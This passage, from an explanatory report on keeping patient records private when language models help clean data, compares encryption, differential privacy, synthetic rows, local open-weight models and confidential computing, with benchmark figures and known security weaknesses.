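Rounding every weight to the nearest 10 kg would also give the same figure each time, with an error of at most 5 kg. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reject this kind of method because it offers no formal guarantee. Someone who knew that Mary weighed either 74 or 76 kg could tell which from the rounded figure, but would remain nearly as unsure if they saw the noisy figure instead. Rounding may still be good enough for a column that the clinic is checking only for misplaced decimal points.

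### How Preempt performed

The tests mostly used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both now old models.

Preempt barely reduced translation quality. On sentences containing names, the similarity of GPT-4o's output to a reference translation, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.287 to 0.278 in German and from 0.432 to 0.419 in French. With a weaker detector for labelling, the French score fell to 0.365. Preempt has to find the false names again in the French text before it can decrypt them, and some are as odd as "Paradise Arnoldo".

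On 50 questions about short invented texts, such as which credit card had the higher balance, every answer was correct. For questions about story summaries with encrypted character names, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.934 for similarity to its answers on the original text, and Gemini 1.5's scored 0.849.

Accuracy fell most on calculations from tables in financial reports, where Preempt added noise to every number except the years. These are GPT-4o's results:

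| ε | Median error in the answer |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 40% |

Some answers were far worse than the medians. Even without noise, a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were off by more than twelve times the correct figure. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues attribute many of the errors in sign or magnitude to unclear questions.

They also compared Preempt with Papillon, in which a small local model rewrites the prompt to leave out personal details. In the translation tests, Preempt caught 97% of the distinct sensitive values and Papillon caught 71%.

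### What happens to the errors in a dirty table

None of these tasks involved cleaning data. Translation and simple look-ups suit Preempt because the answer doesn't depend on the exact value of a phone number. In cleaning, the exact value may be the thing that's wrong. If the clinic encrypted its dates, postcodes and phone numbers digit by digit and added noise to the weights, its five errors would fare like this:

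| Error | What the model might receive | Can the model still find it? |
|---|---|---|
| type 2 diabets | type 2 diabets | Yes, because nothing hides it |
| 1974-11-22 | 6083-57-91 | Yes, but month 57 looks like a second error |
| 0491-570-157 | 7306-218-945 | Yes |
| 800 | 462 | Yes, but NIST's draft forbids encrypting so short a value |
| 710 | 702.7 | Yes |

That is better than redaction, which hid the phone number's hyphens, and much better than HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, which preserved only two of the five errors. But the table happens to contain errors that survive sanitisation well.

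Malformed values are harder to encrypt. FF1 works on a fixed set of characters, and NIST's draft requires software to reject input containing any others. If a receptionist typed the letter O instead of a zero in a phone number, a digits-only version couldn't encrypt it. The tool would have to leave out the row, which hides an error the clinic wants to fix, or send the number unencrypted, which exposes the patient. It could allow letters as well as digits, but then every phone number would be encrypted into a mix of both.

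Encryption also removes the similarity between a value and a mistyped version of it. As with codes, "Okafor" and the misspelling "Okafro" would no longer look alike, and a phone number with one wrong digit would look nothing like the correct one.

Rules that connect columns are lost too, unless the user describes them. An encrypted postcode no longer matches the suburb beside it. For numbers, Preempt accepts a "helper string" that describes a relationship, such as a yearly salary being twelve times the monthly one. It then adds noise to the monthly figure and calculates the yearly one from the result. This works well for financial advice but badly for data cleaning. If someone had typed the yearly salary wrongly, Preempt would replace it with a figure that fits, hiding the error from the model.

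Checksums create a similar problem. If the software encrypts valid card numbers into random digits, most of the results fail the checksum and look like typing errors. If it forces every result to pass, it hides the real typing errors in the original data.

It's unclear whether anyone has measured how much these losses matter in data cleaning. Ganesh and colleagues found that differential privacy is common in research on protecting prompts but absent from the 11 public tools they examined, so there may be little practical experience with it. A version of Preempt for use in other projects is available as *preempt* on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The clinic could run its own test by adding known errors to an invented table and counting how many a tool repairs with and without Preempt. The errors should include letters in phone numbers and contradictions between columns, because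 a test with only stray hyphens and misplaced decimal points would make the method look better than it is.

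## Sending synthetic rows or a description of the data

Preempt disguises the values in a row, but each row it sends still represents a real patient. The clinic could instead send synthetic rows, which are invented records that resemble the real ones. It could also send a metadata-only prompt, which describes the table's columns, types and patterns without including any rows. Like redaction, both work best with tools that use the model to write code. In row-by-row cleaning, the model would correct the synthetic rows rather than the real ones.

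Some ways of making rows use far more of the real table than others. Shuffling uses the most.

### Shuffling each column

Shuffling each column separately, as early versions of PandasAI may have done, breaks the links between columns but keeps every real value. The shuffled sample still contains all five of the clinic's errors, along with the names and phone numbers, which the clinic would have to remove or replace first.

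Rare values also remain in the data sent. If one of the 20 patients in a sample has Huntington's disease, the provider still learns that one of those 20 people has it. Someone who knows that Mary Okafor is in the sample, and that her mother had the disease, could reasonably guess that Mary is the patient who has it.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, tested a milder method called rank swapping, which swaps values within only some columns. On a table of US diabetes data, an attacker who knew a few demographic facts about each person scored 83.5 out of 100 at filling in the other columns, on a scale that gives extra credit for rare values. Always guessing the most common value scored 42.5. Full shuffling should protect people better because it breaks links that rank swapping leaves in place.

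### Drawing rows from a fitted model

A statistical model can learn how common each value is and which values tend to go together, such as type 2 diabetes and older age. A program then draws new rows from the model. These rows are not meant to describe real patients, but a model can memorise real patients' records and reproduce them.

Golob and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 rows of the Adult income table. Their attackers knew everything about a person except which of two income groups they were in, and used the released table to guess. The attackers guessed for people in the original table and for people outside it. An attacker who always gave the same answer would score 50.

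| How the released rows were made | Score, people in the table | Score, people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping rare rows, keeping the rest | 92.8 | 72.8 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 |
| TabDDPM (a diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 |
| Synthpop (a statistical model) | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| MST with differential privacy, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 |

With Synthpop, the attackers did almost as well on people who weren't in the original data, so they were mostly using general patterns, such as graduates earning more. Leaving Mary out of such a table would hardly protect her. TabDDPM, which uses the same technique as many image generators, leaked much more about the people in its training data. On the diabetes data, the attackers' score against it fell from 75.1 to 47.7 when the table grew from 1,000 rows to 100,000, so this kind of model is riskier for a small clinic than for a hospital network.

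### Asking a language model to anonymise the rows

A language model could also do the disguising, although the clinic would have to run it locally to avoid sending out the real records.

Khan, Swati and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-guided LLM-Based Anonymization of Software Analytics Data*, tried this on records of changes to open-source programs. The sensitive values were how many lines each change added and deleted. An attacker knew other facts, such as how many files the change touched, and queried the anonymised table for the sensitive values. The privacy score was the share of queries that gave a different answer on the anonymised table than on the original.

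Khan and colleagues gave Qwen-3-14B and DeepSeek R1 the rows in batches of 50 and told them to add noise. The models often changed 12 lines to 11, or 4 to 5, and were inconsistent between batches. They scored 22% and 16%, well below the 65% required for even the study's lowest privacy level. However, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 had scored roughly 75% to 89% in a preliminary trial on data from the same project, so the low scores may be due more to the models and prompts than to the method itself.

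In the cluster-guided method, a program groups records with similar features and calculates statistics for each group. The model receives only those statistics and returns settings, such as a typical size and spread, for a random generator. The program then uses the generator to replace the sensitive values. Across six projects, the method scored 90.2% for privacy, against 66.0% to 79.5% for four older methods, and the data were about as useful for predicting faulty changes.

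For cleaning, though, the replacement values may leave out the errors that need fixing. Aisha Karimi's weight of 710 kg, for example, would probably become an ordinary weight. The statistics also include each group's real lowest and highest values. One project had 6,527 records in up to 200 groups, or as few as about 33 per group on average. In groups that small, the extremes could describe identifiable people if the records were about patients.

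### Adding differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Preempt applies to single values, can also limit how much a whole patient record affects the synthetic rows. *Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) describes a method that won a US government competition for such data, and a variant of it called MST. The general recipe has four steps:

1. Choose some counts, such as the number of patients with each diagnosis, or with each combination of diagnosis and sex.
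2. Add random noise to every count.
3. Fit a model that agrees with the noisy counts as closely as possible.
4. Draw rows from the model.

As with Preempt's noisy weights, the clinic can save the noisy counts and reuse them every week without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and wants the rows to show how its staff write birth dates. It divides a total ε of 1 equally among ten sets of counts, so each set gets 0.1. A patient adds one to a single count in each set, so Laplace noise with a scale of 10 is enough. (Some methods use bell-shaped noise instead, but the effect is similar.) One possible result is:

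| Date format | Real count | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 03/04/1961 | 940 | 933 |
| 1974-11-22 | 57 | 64 |
| 3 April 1961 | 3 | −5 |
| 04.03.61 | 0 | 6 |

The count for the format with 57 patients has only about a one in 600 chance of falling to zero or below. The count for the format with three patients has a 37% chance, so that format can easily be missing from the synthetic rows. A format that nobody used has the same 37% chance of getting a count of three or more, so the model may write code for an error that doesn't exist.

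The noise stays the same size however many patients there are. In a hospital network with a million patients, a format that appeared in 0.3% of rows would have a count of 3,000, and noise of 10 wouldn't matter. In the five-row table no count can exceed five, so the same noise would make every count useless. Rare errors and small tables are both hard to describe this way because differential privacy has to hide anything that depends on one or two people.

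The clinic also has to list the possible values without looking at the data, so "Type 2 diabets" gets a count only if somebody thought of that misspelling in advance. It has to group weights into ranges, and if the top range is "200 kg or more", the 710 no longer looks like 71.0 with a missing decimal point.

*AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) improved how a program chooses which counts to measure. It starts with each column separately, then looks for the combination of columns that its current model gets most wrong, allowing for the noise a new measurement would add. It picks with some randomness, because the choice itself could reveal something about the patients. It then measures that combination, refits the model and repeats until it has used up the privacy budget, ε. About 90% of the budget goes to measuring and 10% to choosing.

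McKenna and colleagues tested AIM on six tables of 1,304 to 989,818 records, with ε from 0.01 to 100. On counts across three columns, its average error was 8.4 times smaller than MST's and 1.3 times smaller than the best rival's. It can be slow, and one table took nine hours at ε = 1. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for car sensor data, uses AIM because it had come first in a benchmark.

Synthesis can also introduce errors. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023) found that MST at ε = 10 produced children's records that broke some of the logical rules real ones follow. If the same happened with a patient table, the model might try to repair contradictions that exist only in the synthetic rows.

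Raising ε makes synthetic numeric data more useful but weakens the privacy protection. Golob and colleagues found that at ε of 1 or less, MST and AIM made a California housing table so coarse that a model trained on the synthetic rows predicted worse than guessing the average. At ε of 10 or more, the rows were about half as useful as real ones, but most of the measured protection was gone by ε = 10. One attack on MST's version of the income table scored 16.0 at ε = 0.1, 24.1 at 10 and 25.4 at 1,000.

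### Making a few private examples

A cleaning prompt needs only a few rows, so the clinic may not have to synthesise a whole table. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate single examples one token at a time. For each token, a program draws some private records at random and splits them into groups. A trusted model uses each group to estimate the next token. The program combines these estimates, adds noise and picks the token with the highest score. The user can then send the finished examples to an untrusted model any number of times.

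Tang and colleagues tested this on text, using GPT-3 Babbage, now a very old model. These are its accuracy scores with four examples in the prompt, except in the first column:

| Task | No examples | Examples invented without private data | Private, ε = 1 | Private, ε = 8 | No privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 47.9% | 68.0% | 64.1% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Sorting DBPedia entries by topic | 30.4% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 82.3% |
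| Sorting questions by type | 35.4% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Finding directors' names | 47.9% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% | 80.1% |

The private examples reduced accuracy only slightly because they only had to be typical, but a cleaning job often needs untypical examples. If Daniel Reyes is the only patient whose birth date starts with the year, his record can influence only one group at a time, and the other groups outweigh that one.

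In *DP-TabICL*, Carey, Bhaila and colleagues (2024) tried two designs for tables. The local design randomly changes values in every record before anyone collects it. If ten yes/no columns share an ε of 1, each value stays correct only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A program then estimates the original proportions and draws example rows from the estimate.

The global design caps extreme values, then splits real records into groups and turns each group's noisy averages into one example row. With a cap of 300 kg, the clinic's five weights average 121.6 kg before any noise is added. That average matches none of the real weights and doesn't reveal the missing decimal point. For text columns, the design uses the most common value, so the example row would show the usual date format instead of the odd one.

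Carey and colleagues tested Llama-2, another very old model, on yes/no predictions from eight tables, with ε from 1 to 50. With the local design, one example and ε = 1, accuracy on the Adult income table was 78%, against 38% for the better of two conventional methods. However, always answering "no" would have scored about 75%, because about that share of the people in the table belong to the lower income group, and the model answered "no" 92% of the time. On an evenly balanced housing table, accuracy was 53% with one example and 58% with four.

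### Keeping only the pattern of each value

Many cleaning jobs depend on how staff wrote a value rather than on the value itself. A program can replace every digit with a random digit and every letter with a random letter, leaving spaces and punctuation alone. It can also use symbols, so that Helen Tran's 0491-570-157 becomes `dddd-ddd-ddd`. Symbols are safer for dates, since random digits, like encryption, could produce impossible months. In symbols, Mary's and Helen's rows look like this:

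```
Aaaa Aaaaaa;dd/dd/dddd;A;dddd;dddd ddd ddd;aaaa d aaaaaaa;dd.d
Aaaaa Aaaa;dd/dd/dddd;A;dddd;dddd-ddd-ddd;aaaaaaaaaaaa;dd.d
```

Unlike encryption, replacing values with patterns needs no key, and nobody can reverse it. It also works on malformed values that encryption can't handle. For example, a letter O typed in a phone number would show up as a letter in the pattern.

Four of the clinic's five errors would still show across the full table: the odd date format, the hyphens, the three-digit postcode and the weight with no decimal point. The misspelt diagnosis would appear only as a shorter word. The model also couldn't tell that Helen's 17 must be a day, so the clinic would have to tell it that the day comes first.

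Patterns can still identify people because they preserve the length of each word. All five patients' names have different patterns, so anyone with the clinic's patient list could match each row to a person. In a diagnosis column, `aaaa d aaaaaaaa` is almost certainly type 2 diabetes. The clinic can reduce this risk by using one symbol for each word in a name, or by leaving names out.

### Writing the rows by hand

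Hand-written rows, like those PandasAI once accepted as a custom head, contain nothing from the real table except what the writer has noticed. Two are enough to show the model all five kinds of error:

```
Jane Example;25/12/1970;F;2000;0491 570 313;migrane;68.0
John Example;1970-12-25;M;800;0491-570-110;asthma;680
```

The provider learns what columns the clinic has and what tends to go wrong in them, but nothing about any patient. However, the synthetic rows omit errors nobody has spotted, so the code may crash on the real table or, worse, silently skip those errors.

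English medical research already uses a similar approach. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes how OpenSAFELY gives researchers random dummy data with the same structure as the real records. The researchers write their code using the dummy data, then submit the code to run where the real records are held. They receive only results that reviewers have checked for identifying details. Researchers used OpenSAFELY to analyse millions of patients' records during the COVID-19 pandemic.

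A model can write the invented rows too. In Tang and colleagues' tests, examples that the model made up from an instruction alone were nearly as good as private ones for sorting news, but much worse for DBPedia, which has 14 topics. *SynLLM* (2025) also gives the model column types, statistics and correlations from a medical table and asks for rows that fit, so only those summaries leave the secure system.

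### Describing the table

The model may not need example rows. Pawlak and colleagues' program automatically describes a table, giving the type of each column and the range of each numeric one. If a text column has 50 or fewer different values, the program lists them all. Otherwise, it gives the number of different values and three examples. For a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife, the description was 4,018 bytes, about 300 times smaller than the table. The model used this description to write a program that ranked species by the cost of the damage.

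That format would be a poor choice for the clinic. With only five patients, it would list every name and phone number. With 1,000 patients, it would still give three real names and three real numbers as examples. A description based on patterns does better:

```
Name: text, 5 different values
Date of birth: dd/dd/dddd (4), dddd-dd-dd (1)
  in dd/dd/dddd: first part 3 to 30, second part 4 to 12
Sex: F (3), M (2)
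Postcode: dddd (4), ddd (1)
Phone: dddd ddd ddd (4), dddd-ddd-ddd (1)
Diagnosis: asthma, hypertension, migraine,
  type 2 diabetes, type 2 diabets
Weight (kg): 62.3 to 710
```

All five errors are visible here, and the second line for birth dates shows that the day comes first. ProfiliTable's scores fell when it had only a fixed summary of basic column information, so what goes into the description affects the results.

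Some of these lines still disclose personal data. As with Splunk's summary statistics, the highest and lowest weights are real patients' values. The clinic could instead write "most values between 60 and 100, one above 300". In a larger table, the list of diagnoses might include a disease that only one patient has. Leaving out every diagnosis with fewer than ten patients would protect that person, but it would also hide most misspellings, which are rare too. A better filter would check the rare diagnoses against a public medical list on the clinic's own computers and send only those that aren't on it, so correctly spelt rare diseases would stay at the clinic.

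Column names can also reveal sensitive information. The provider can infer from a heading such as "HIV viral load" what kind of patients the table covers. But renaming it "column 7" can make the model perform worse. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) found that language models made much less accurate predictions from two public tables without column names and a description of the task.

The clinic could get a formal privacy guarantee by applying differential privacy to the description itself. *MAPLE* (2026), a method for generating synthetic text, uses AIM to produce differentially private metadata before any of it enters a prompt. As before, the small counts in the clinic's table would be indistinguishable from the noise.

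Pawlak and colleagues ran only a very small test of whether descriptions are enough, with three tasks on one table of disasters and three attempts at each. Two of the four model set-ups passed every time, while the weakest fitted a trend correctly in only one of three attempts. None of the tasks involved cleaning data. In another project, they had to show the model a complete bank statement because they couldn't describe its layout well enough. The customer chose non-critical statements of its own for this.

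Their system also saves the returned program and reuses it on later tables with the same structure. A clinic that cleans its patient list every week would then contact the model once, instead of 52 times a year.

### Letting the model use only fixed tools

Code written from a description can still damage the table or send data to an outside website when it runs. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) therefore stops the model from running code or reading the data directly. The model can only use a set of 100 prepared tools, which do things like average a column or filter rows. The tools can't change the original table. When one produces a new table, it saves the result locally and gives the model only the file's name.

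K and colleagues tested 15 open models on 2,063 questions about 114 public tables. The hard questions often needed more than 15 tool calls in a row. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Easy, tools | Hard, tools | Hard, writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.3% | 69.6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.5% | 46.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.5% | 7.5% | 46.9% |

The comparison somewhat favours code, because the models that wrote code also saw five real rows, and K and colleagues kept only questions that other models had solved with code. But missing rows probably weren't the main problem. When gpt-oss-120b had to use the tools but was given five rows and a correct program as hints, it still scored only 74.9%. Small changes to column names in the questions, such as a space instead of an underscore, cut its score from 69.6% to 61.0%.

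The tools don't keep everything private either. K and colleagues removed the tools that returned individual rows, but a model could still filter the clinic's table to postcode 3056 and get the average weight. Only Mary lives there, so the average would be her exact weight. The system shortens error messages to 500 characters, but that is enough to hold about seven of the clinic's rows.

InData's tools answer questions about the data but don't clean it. A cleaning version would need tools that edit a copy of the table, like the set of OpenRefine operations in AutoDCWorkflow. It would also need a minimum group size for averages, so that no answer described a single patient. K and colleagues limit the number of calls, but warn that many harmless-looking totals can together reveal private information. For highly confidential data, they recommend running the model locally.

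## Running the model where the data is held: the UCL benchmark

If the model runs on the clinic's own computer, nobody has to disguise Mary Okafor's row. The model can use the real values, and error messages that contain them, and no other company receives the data. But the model has to be small enough for the clinic's hardware, and smaller models tend to make more mistakes.

In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), mostly from University College London (UCL), measured how well open-weight models prepare real survey data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it.

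### Why researchers can't send the records out

The data came from Next Steps, a study that has followed people in England born in 1989–90 from age 14 to 32. Researchers get it from the UK Data Service under a licence. The service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) prohibits them from processing such data with any internet-based tool unless they have written permission.

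The guide's first reason is that researchers have to delete the data when a project ends, which they can't guarantee once it is on someone else's server. The second is that some AI tools' terms let the vendor reuse or train on whatever users upload, which could compromise the owners' copyright. This concern also applies to questionnaires and other documentation, so even a researcher who plans to include only metadata in a prompt should ask first.

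The ban covers data that the service considers "effectively anonymised", so a researcher who sent records to the provider would break the licence even after showing that they weren't personal data for the provider. Tools that run entirely on the researcher's device and send nothing out are exempt. More sensitive data, such as electronic health records, usually stays in a trusted research environment, a secure system with little or no internet access.

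### 20 tasks and 102 variables

Experienced researchers had already written and checked scripts that turn the raw Next Steps files into a clean table. Nixon and colleagues divided that work into 20 tasks, which together produce 102 variables, or columns. One task combines answers from several survey rounds into a single column for sex, with as few gaps as possible. Others produce body mass index (BMI) or income at different ages.

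Each model received detailed instructions and a description of the raw columns. It then wrote a script in R, a programming language common in health and social research. It ran the script in a closed local environment and revised it if it failed. Every model attempted every task three times.

A program compared the results cell by cell with the human-made table. A column of categories counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while a column of numbers had to match almost exactly. A task counted as complete only if all its columns passed.

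| Model | Hardware needed | Variables produced correctly | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 24 GB graphics card or 32 GB Mac | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 GB graphics card or 32 GB Mac | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8–16 GB graphics card or standard laptop | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 24 GB graphics card or 32 GB Mac | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24 GB graphics card or 32 GB Mac | 73.9% | 61.7% |
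| Qwen3.5-9B | 8–16 GB graphics card or standard laptop | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 8–16 GB graphics card or standard laptop | 52.6% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 GB graphics card, or none | No valid output | No valid output |

Gemma 4 E4B failed because it couldn't reliably answer in the format the agent software required, so it might do better with a different tool. Larger models generally scored higher, but the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Ministral, which has 14 billion.

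The seven working models completed the language and region tasks in all 21 runs but never completed the housing tenure task. BMI has the same definition everywhere, but this survey has its own housing categories, which the models had to work out from the column descriptions. A clinic's own appointment codes would probably cause similar trouble.

Nixon and colleagues didn't test any hosted models, so their results don't show how much accuracy a clinic would lose by running a model locally. The tasks involved recoding and merging columns but didn't include repairing typing errors such as "diabets". Because the human-written scripts are public on GitHub, some models may have been trained on them.

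### Shorter instructions

The detailed prompts spelled out the logic for each variable, and writing them takes a researcher time. Nixon and colleagues also tried brief prompts, such as one asking for "one consolidated variable named sex". Gemma 4 31B still produced more correct variables than any other model, but its score fell from 85.9% to 61.4%.

Missing answers caused much of the loss. The human-made table distinguishes, for example, people who refused to answer from people to whom the question didn't apply. When Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, Gemma's score rose to 74.5% with brief prompts and 94.1% with detailed ones.

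That can change a study's findings. Ministral coded people to whom the income question didn't apply as 1 instead of −1, so the analysis treated them as having an income. This raised the estimated income difference between White and Black African participants from £54 to £165. The script had run without warnings and the column looked normal.

Gemma's data gave exactly the same results as the human-made table in all six analyses that Nixon and colleagues repeated. However, every variable in those analyses came from a task that Gemma had completed in all three runs, so the analyses don't show what would happen to a study that used Gemma's housing or education variables.

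### Hardware and staff time

A model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 GB of memory at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts that to about 16 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card. The hardware in the table assumes compressed models. Nixon and colleagues used a UCL computing facility, so a compressed model on a desktop card may score somewhat lower than in their benchmark.

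The cheapest ready-made machine among Dragos's examples cost $6,950, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese version of anoni.net's report on the Dragos test. Dragos thought that, for most teams, running a model in-house made sense only for their most sensitive work.

Checking the output may cost more than the machine. Gemma got about 14 of the 102 variables wrong, and nothing in the output marks which ones. Suppose a researcher needs 45 minutes to write the code for one variable and 15 minutes to check it:

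| Method | Checking all 102 | Rewriting the wrong ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | 77 hours |
| Gemma, detailed prompts | 26 hours | 11 hours | 36 hours |
| Gemma, brief prompts | 26 hours | 30 hours | 55 hours |
| Ministral, detailed prompts | 26 hours | 36 hours | 62 hours |

These times are only illustrative, because Nixon and colleagues didn't time anyone. The totals also exclude the time spent writing the prompts and are based on the assumption that the researcher catches every mistake.

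Spot checks save time but miss too many errors. A researcher who checked ten of Gemma's variables at random would have about a one in five chance of finding nothing wrong. Running each task several times and comparing the results would catch some errors, but not those the model makes every time.

Under the 95% rule, the diagnosis column in a table of 1,000 patients would count as correct even if 50 of the diagnoses were wrong. A researcher studying averages might accept that, but a clinic that uses the table to treat people can't. The clinic should have the script list every changed diagnosis beside the original for someone to review.

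### How a local model can still leak data

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a scan run with the security company Censys found 175,108 exposed computers running Ollama. Nearly half let the model use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. If the clinic's model were exposed like this and could open the patient table, a stranger might be able to get Mary's diagnosis just by asking the model for it.

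Exposed servers are also vulnerable to bugs in their software. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker send the server a specially made file and read parts of its memory without logging in. That memory could contain recent prompts.

Data can leak without an attacker. Ollama's cloud mode sends prompts to outside servers, even though the analyst is using the same program as for local models. A model with a web search tool could put a patient's name into a search. A backup program may copy a local tool's logs to an outside cloud service.

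The clinic can prevent most of this by blocking the model's computer from the internet after installing the software, and by treating its logs as patient records. It also needs to control who can use the machine. The UK Data Service bans storing some of its more restricted data on personal devices, so a researcher couldn't keep that data on a gaming computer at home to run the model there.

### Confidential computing

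A clinic that needs a larger model than it can run itself could use confidential computing, in which the hardware is meant to stop the hosting company from reading the data, even while the model is processing it. The data is processed in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host doesn't have. Recent Nvidia hardware extends this protection to the graphics processors that run the model.

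The clinic also needs evidence that it is dealing with a real enclave running the right software. Remote attestation provides this, in roughly the order that Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
2. The clinic's program asks for a report. The processors sign one that contains the fingerprint, using keys that the manufacturer built into the chips.
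3. The clinic's program checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the published one for the approved software.
4. If both are right, it encrypts Mary's row so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and sends it.
5. The model processes the row inside the enclave, which encrypts the answer and sends it back.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between the processors slows a small Llama model by less than 7% and has almost no effect on the speed of a larger one. Methods that compute on data without decrypting it do not need an enclave, but *OTRO* (2026) describes them as too slow for interactive use.

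On 16 September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running its models on dedicated machines. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that existing customers pay nothing extra for it. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can read customers' data. Both can presumably still see which customer is connecting, when, and how much data the customer sends.

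Cohere also says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner couldn't establish whether the check happens for each request or only when the machine starts. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up. A matching fingerprint shows only which software is running, and that software could still save prompts. Cohere planned to publish the code so that outside auditors could see whether it does.

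### Attacks on enclaves

Enclaves aren't designed to withstand someone with physical access to the running machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, points out that the company hosting the machine is usually the one the enclave is supposed to keep out. Customers therefore still have to trust that company not to tamper with the hardware.

Other attacks target the attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first generation of these chips. An attacker with that secret could presumably sign a false attestation report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers an attack in which a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, tested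 seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

Ordinary software mistakes have caused the recent break-ins. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says Phala, which runs models only in enclaves, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped after the Dragos test. The breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In early November, an attacker ran malicious code at another enclave provider, NEAR AI, through an administrative route that had no password. The flaw was in the approved software, so checking the fingerprint wouldn't have revealed it.

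Intermediaries can also weaken the protection. Miller describes a flaw at the reseller Venice, whose servers handled the key for encrypting answers. An insider there could have substituted another key and read the answers, which in a cleaning job would include the corrected diagnoses.

Audits can find such problems before an attacker does. Meta uses enclaves for WhatsApp's AI features. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues that the security company Trail of Bits found in that system. Eight of them could have let attackers bypass the privacy protection.

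### An institution's approved cloud

Many universities and hospitals already have a contract with a cloud company that includes hosted models, often with zero data retention. This lets staff use larger models without maintaining hardware. The cloud company's systems still process readable text, so the institution relies on the contract and its own settings to protect the data.

| Where the model runs | Who might read Mary's row | What the clinic relies on |
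|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own computer | Its staff, or an intruder on its network | Its own security |
| An approved cloud | The same people, plus the cloud company's staff or an intruder there | The contract and the settings |
| An enclave | The clinic's staff, or someone who defeats the hardware or exploits the software in it | The chip makers, the enclave's software and the attestation check |

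Enclaves protect better against a curious employee or a break-in at the host, but they are newer and harder to check. A hospital that has a well-managed cloud contract but nobody who can interpret an attestation report may be better off with the contract.

A researcher using Next Steps would need written permission for either kind of cloud, because both work over the internet. The UK Data Service asks applicants to state the exact product and service tier, the files and the purpose. It says it frequently approves low-risk requests with suitable safeguards, but it may have to consult the data's owners first, so researchers should apply early.
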